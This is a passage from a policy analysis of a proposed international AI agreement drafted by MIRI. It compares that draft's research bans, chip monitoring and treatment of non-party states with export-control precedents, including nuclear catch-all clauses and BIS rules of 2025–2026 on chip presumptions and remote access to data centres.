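Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict the research itself. Besides steady gains and sudden jumps, they worry that different approaches to AI might need far less hardware, which would make a limit on chips little use. According to MIRI, the restricted areas would include methods that greatly reduce the computation needed for training, training spread across distant machines, and more efficient AI chips. The ban would thus slow the improvements in both algorithms and hardware that put pressure on the limits. If it worked, the yearly measurement would hardly change.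 A large fall would be evidence that somebody was breaking the rules or that the ban was too narrow.

The draft acknowledges that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". The ban would stop useful work along with dangerous work, since a method that makes training cheaper also helps a hospital or a university. The aim is to keep the ban narrow outside AI, but it may have to be broad within AI. Inspectors can count chips, but a new algorithm may exist only in a few people's heads, so enforcement would rely on interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence and checks that monitored training runs use only approved methods.

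Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That argument is getting weaker as AI systems do more of the work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very demanding code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier, and treats the increase as a sign of help from AI. A small group with good models might soon do research that once required a large laboratory, which would leave inspectors with fewer people to interview.

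A ban would also make the limits harder to set. Almost every estimate in the table above depends on published models and papers. If researchers stopped publishing, the Technical Body would know less about what a secret project could do, and its own measurement would reflect only the methods it knew about.

If *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is right about scale, one could reply to Scher and colleagues that the cap on computation will achieve most of what they want without a ban on research. That is some reason to exempt research that helps only in very large training runs, which the agreement would forbid anyway. But the cap would not address methods that make small clusters much more capable, or training across many small sites. A ban limited to research on those two would be easier to defend than the MIRI draft's wider one, though inspectors would still struggle to enforce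 it. Without any ban, the parties would have to keep lowering the threshold towards ordinary computers or accept that it controls less each year.

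## Covering what the list misses

Even a list with up-to-date limits covers only the goods it describes, and only when they are exported from a country that applies it. A buyer may find a useful item that has no entry, or a chip whose designer has understated its performance. The buyer may also rent listed chips in a third country, or buy from a supplier country that never joined the agreement. Governments have tried remedies for all of these, most of which require judging the customer as well as the goods.

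### What an exporter has to know

The nuclear suppliers wrote a second list after Iraq's purchases, but no list can name everything a weapons programme buys. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) therefore added a "catch-all" clause to its guidelines at its 2004 plenary in Göteborg. According to the NSG's history, the clause gives governments a legal basis for controlling nuclear-related goods on neither list if they "are or may be intended" for a nuclear weapons programme. For example, an ordinary vacuum pump that could be exported to a brewery without a licence would need one if it were going to a nuclear weapons factory.

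How much the exporter must know depends on national law. Under the European Union's dual-use regulation, an exporter needs a licence if its government has told it that the goods are or may be meant for such weapons. If the exporter becomes aware of this itself, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. American law applies if the exporter knows of the forbidden use or if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has informed it. "Knowledge" includes being aware that such use is highly probable and deliberately avoiding the facts, so a company can't protect itself by not asking. Exporters don't have to investigate every customer, but if an order looks odd, BIS expects them to ask about the end use and, if doubts remain, to request advice or a licence.

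How well a catch-all clause works depends on what the exporter or its government knows about the buyer. A government may not want to tell a private firm what its intelligence services have learned, and a competitor abroad may hear nothing and take the order. The NSG partly addresses the second problem. Since 1992 its members have notified one another when they refuse a sale of dual-use goods, and they agreed to consult the government that refused before approving such a sale themselves.

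An AI catch-all would also need a forbidden use that a seller can recognise. A maker of cooling units has no way of knowing what its customer will train. It could find out whether the site is on the register of covered chip clusters that the MIRI draft would create, if the Coalition Technical Body answered such questions with a yes or no. The draft already has a duty that resembles a catch-all. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, in a post defending the agreement, explains that parties would have to make it unlawful to "equip" or otherwise enable banned research anywhere. That reaches unlisted goods, but without a licensing step a government might learn of the sale only after delivery. An annex could add one:

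> **Unlisted goods.** (1) An exporter needs a licence for goods not listed in the annexes if it knows, or its government has told it, that they are for a forbidden training run or for a covered chip cluster missing from the register. (2) An exporter also counts as knowing this if it is aware of a high probability that it is true or deliberately avoids finding out. (3) A government that refuses a licence notifies the other parties, and they consult it before approving a similar sale to that buyer.

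### Presuming that a chip is controlled

BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090 because a foundry can't easily check what its customer says about them. The foundry's contract may forbid it to study the design file, and BIS notes that performance is hard to assess from the file anyway. A packaging company may later build the die into a much faster product. BIS used to tell foundries to be suspicious of products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but then found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed 3A090's limits.

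The presumption dates from January 2025 and covers logic chips made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a finer one, or with non-planar transistors. How a foundry can rebut it depends on who designed the chip. BIS started with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing. It also accepted "authorised" designers from Taiwan and certain partner countries, provided the foundry reported every quarter on what it made for them. Since April 2026, authorised designers have had to apply for approval, and their temporary status ends 180 days after they apply.

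Other designers had to rely on a count from the foundry or one of 24 approved packagers showing that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For comparison, Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion.

The November 2026 rule closed this route to many of them. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, BIS no longer accepts a transistor count if the designer or its ultimate parent company is based in China, Russia or another country of concern. The same applies to designers from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Only the designer's own status with BIS can now rebut the presumption. Chinese-owned designers can't obtain that status, so a foundry needs a licence to export their chips. 이 describes the aim as stopping Chinese investors from obtaining AI chips through front companies in third countries.

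The change also burdens honest designers. Before November, a Malaysian start-up that designed a network chip with eight billion transistors could have cleared it with a packager's statement. Now the start-up has to pass a US government review, or its foundry has to apply for a licence, even if nobody doubts the transistor count. Small designers were the main users of the old route. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean, and 이 reports fears that these firms and Samsung's foundry will suffer.

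A treaty could probably work with a weaker presumption than BIS uses. BIS has to rely on the designer's reputation because it has no inspectors in foreign packaging plants. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would monitor packaging and testing, so they could see how a doubtful chip performs. The specimen entry for accelerators therefore presumes a chip is controlled only when it has at least 30 billion transistors and its maker supplies no figures. That rule treats Malaysian and American designers alike, which would matter to any government deciding whether to join.

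### Renting instead of buying

A customer who rents a chip in a foreign data centre can use it without anything crossing a border. BIS advised in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that they need a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company wherever it operates, according to Tolomia's *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (2026). Such a company could still rent those chips from somebody else.

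The United States had tried to deal with this before, through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* predicted that it would leave only small gaps for Chinese customers of foreign data centres. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the rule of November 2026 formally repealed it.

The new rule still controls the chips, not the rental contract. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that supplies more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one, according to Morrison Foerster. If a data centre takes on such customers later, whoever owns or operates it needs the licence. Operators that already served them have 90 days,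 until 17 February 2027. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, the software shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to the five countries named above, unless the buyer is an American company that meets certain conditions.

The threshold is easier to picture in H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100-equivalents

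DeepSeek's V3 cluster of 2,048 H800s would have been 2.7 times the threshold. But the threshold is about 47 times the MIRI draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster. The draft also bans training above 10^24 operations, and a cluster at the threshold, 758 H100s, would reach that number in about 15 days at the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume. As chips improve, fewer of them will fit under the threshold. Already, 200 of Nvidia's B300s are enough to reach it, and they fill fewer than three racks.

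The rule leaves out high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which does little harm because the older controls on selling it to China remain. The threshold counts only arithmetic, which is a bigger weakness. Nvidia's H20 falls outside the numerical limits of 3A090, so a data centre full of H20s would apparently not count at all, although the chip is very good at running trained models.

Early criticism is partly about how the government made the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release, states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new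 restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the government also skipped the usual public comment period and is taking comments afterwards. Skipping it seems defensible after the rush of HBM shipments in December 2024, though it meant nobody outside the government could point out errors beforehand.

The legal criticism is more serious. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about earlier deployments contestable. Data centre operators who served Chinese customers before November could point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions, and they will object if BIS now treats that business as a violation.

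The commercial cost appeared quickly. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that was delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), and banks have put related loans on hold. The rule also does not address chips that smugglers have already brought into China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate these at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. If each H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million H100s, or about 1,400 times the rule's threshold.

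The MIRI draft deals with remote use by monitoring the chips.

| | US rule of November 2026 | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | About 758 H100-equivalents | More than 16 H100-equivalents |
| Whose use counts | Companies from China and other embargoed places | Everybody's |
| What somebody has to check | The customer's headquarters and owners | The work the chips are doing |
| Main cost | Lost business and research into ownership | Resident inspectors and exposed trade secrets |

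Monitoring is the better fit for a treaty about dangerous training. If inspectors can see that the chips are running permitted work, it doesn't matter who owns the customer, and a dangerous training run by an American company would be as visible as one by a Chinese company. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that the same checks would stop non-parties from using the coalition's chips remotely. But some of the monitoring methods are still unproven at the scale of a large data centre, while the US rule needs no new technology and could take effect within days.

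Monitoring also misses chips that a company from a party state rents in a country outside the agreement, where no inspector can go. An annex could close that gap by reversing the American rule. Each party would forbid its own companies to rent more than 16 H100-equivalents in a non-party state unless the data centre accepts inspection.

### Sellers outside the agreement

The Zangger Committee's list bound no one outside the NPT, and two important suppliers, France and China, did not join the treaty until 1992. China reportedly sold heavy water and enriched uranium to Argentina in the early 1980s without asking for safeguards, although both had been on the list since 1974. France said it would act as if it had signed the treaty. In the mid-1970s it agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, which American officials feared would produce plutonium for bombs. The contracts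 required safeguards, which was the list's main condition. The sales were still a problem because Committee members would achieve little by refusing to make such sales while France was willing to make them.

The remedy was the NSG, which a supplier could join without accepting the treaty. This brought France in quickly, but China did not join until 2004. The drawback was that no treaty obliged members to follow the guidelines. The members also found it hard to apply their rules to a large country outside the group. In 2008 they exempted India from the rule that a buyer must put all its nuclear activities under safeguards, even though India's nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

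For AI hardware, China would be the most important supplier to stay outside the controls. Huawei shipped the equivalent of 132,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025, which was only about 3 percent of that quarter's shipments but enough for 64 clusters the size of the one that trained DeepSeek's V3. That small share is reassuring to a government that wants to keep its lead over China, but it should not reassure one that fears a single dangerous training run, because Huawei could supply many such projects at home or abroad.

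China has firms that make 7-nanometre chips and are developing HBM, and two toolmakers, Naura and AMEC, that sell etching and deposition machines. Foreign lithography machines are the hardest to replace. A Chinese team reportedly had a prototype EUV machine in 2025, but the machine had not yet produced working chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes China's progress on all these steps as slow because the hardware is so complex.

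Controls may speed up the growth of China's chip industry. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese AI companies may respond to the remote access rule by training models at home and running the finished models abroad. If they do, Chinese chipmakers will gain customers who used to rent Nvidia's chips. The United States may still benefit on balance, since those customers would be using slower chips for some years, but China's chip industry would be larger by the time of any later treaty.

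### Whether the main suppliers are enough

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an agreement can work even if some countries don't join. If the United States, China and their close allies all belonged, the team thinks it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware, because the supply chain is so narrow. Outsiders would have only the chips they already owned, and those would wear out. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters, while outsiders would face import bans on their AI services, then sanctions, and in extreme cases the sabotage or destruction of their hardware.

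This claim is only about doing without small countries. It is not a reason to expect success without China, and the team calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join. A coalition of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would control most of today's supply but leave out China, which can already make accelerators.

The best reply to the MIRI team starts from the team's own premises. The team believes that one unaligned superintelligence, built anywhere, would undo everything the members had given up, yet it asks for adherence that only matches or exceeds the NPT's. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, North Korea left it, and all four have nuclear weapons. The post cites the sanctions on North Korea as an example of how the world can respond to a state that breaks the rules, but North Korea kept its weapons. By MIRI's reasoning,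 the world might not survive even one such exception in AI, although it has so far survived four to the nuclear rules.

The team can answer that nuclear outsiders could make their own plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas an AI outsider could not make its own advanced chips. That difference is real, but better algorithms would offset the loss of chips for a time. Suppose a quarter of an outsider's original stock fails each year, so that none is left after four years. After three years, a quarter of the chips remain. If algorithms have improved threefold each year, each remaining chip can do as much as 27 could at the start, and together they can do 6.75 times as much as the original stock could (0.25 × 27). The last chips fail a year later. At Gundlach's slower rate of 1.6-fold a year, the peak comes after about two years and is only 1.3 times the starting level.

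The outsider might therefore be most dangerous a few years after the agreement starts. The team concedes that research outside the coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's hardware advantage, but expects that a state with few chips would need many years to do this. The team may be right, especially if most algorithmic gains depend on large-scale training. But the outsider would also start with everything researchers had published before the agreement, and might hire some of those researchers.

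A coalition that includes both the United States and China could probably manage a few outsiders with small stocks of chips. An outsider with tens of thousands would be much harder to manage, so the coalition should try to reduce such stocks rather than wait for the chips to wear out. It could offer to buy them. At mid-2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million, which is little compared with the cost of sabotage or war. A commercial data centre owner might sell, but a government determined to build superintelligence would refuse.
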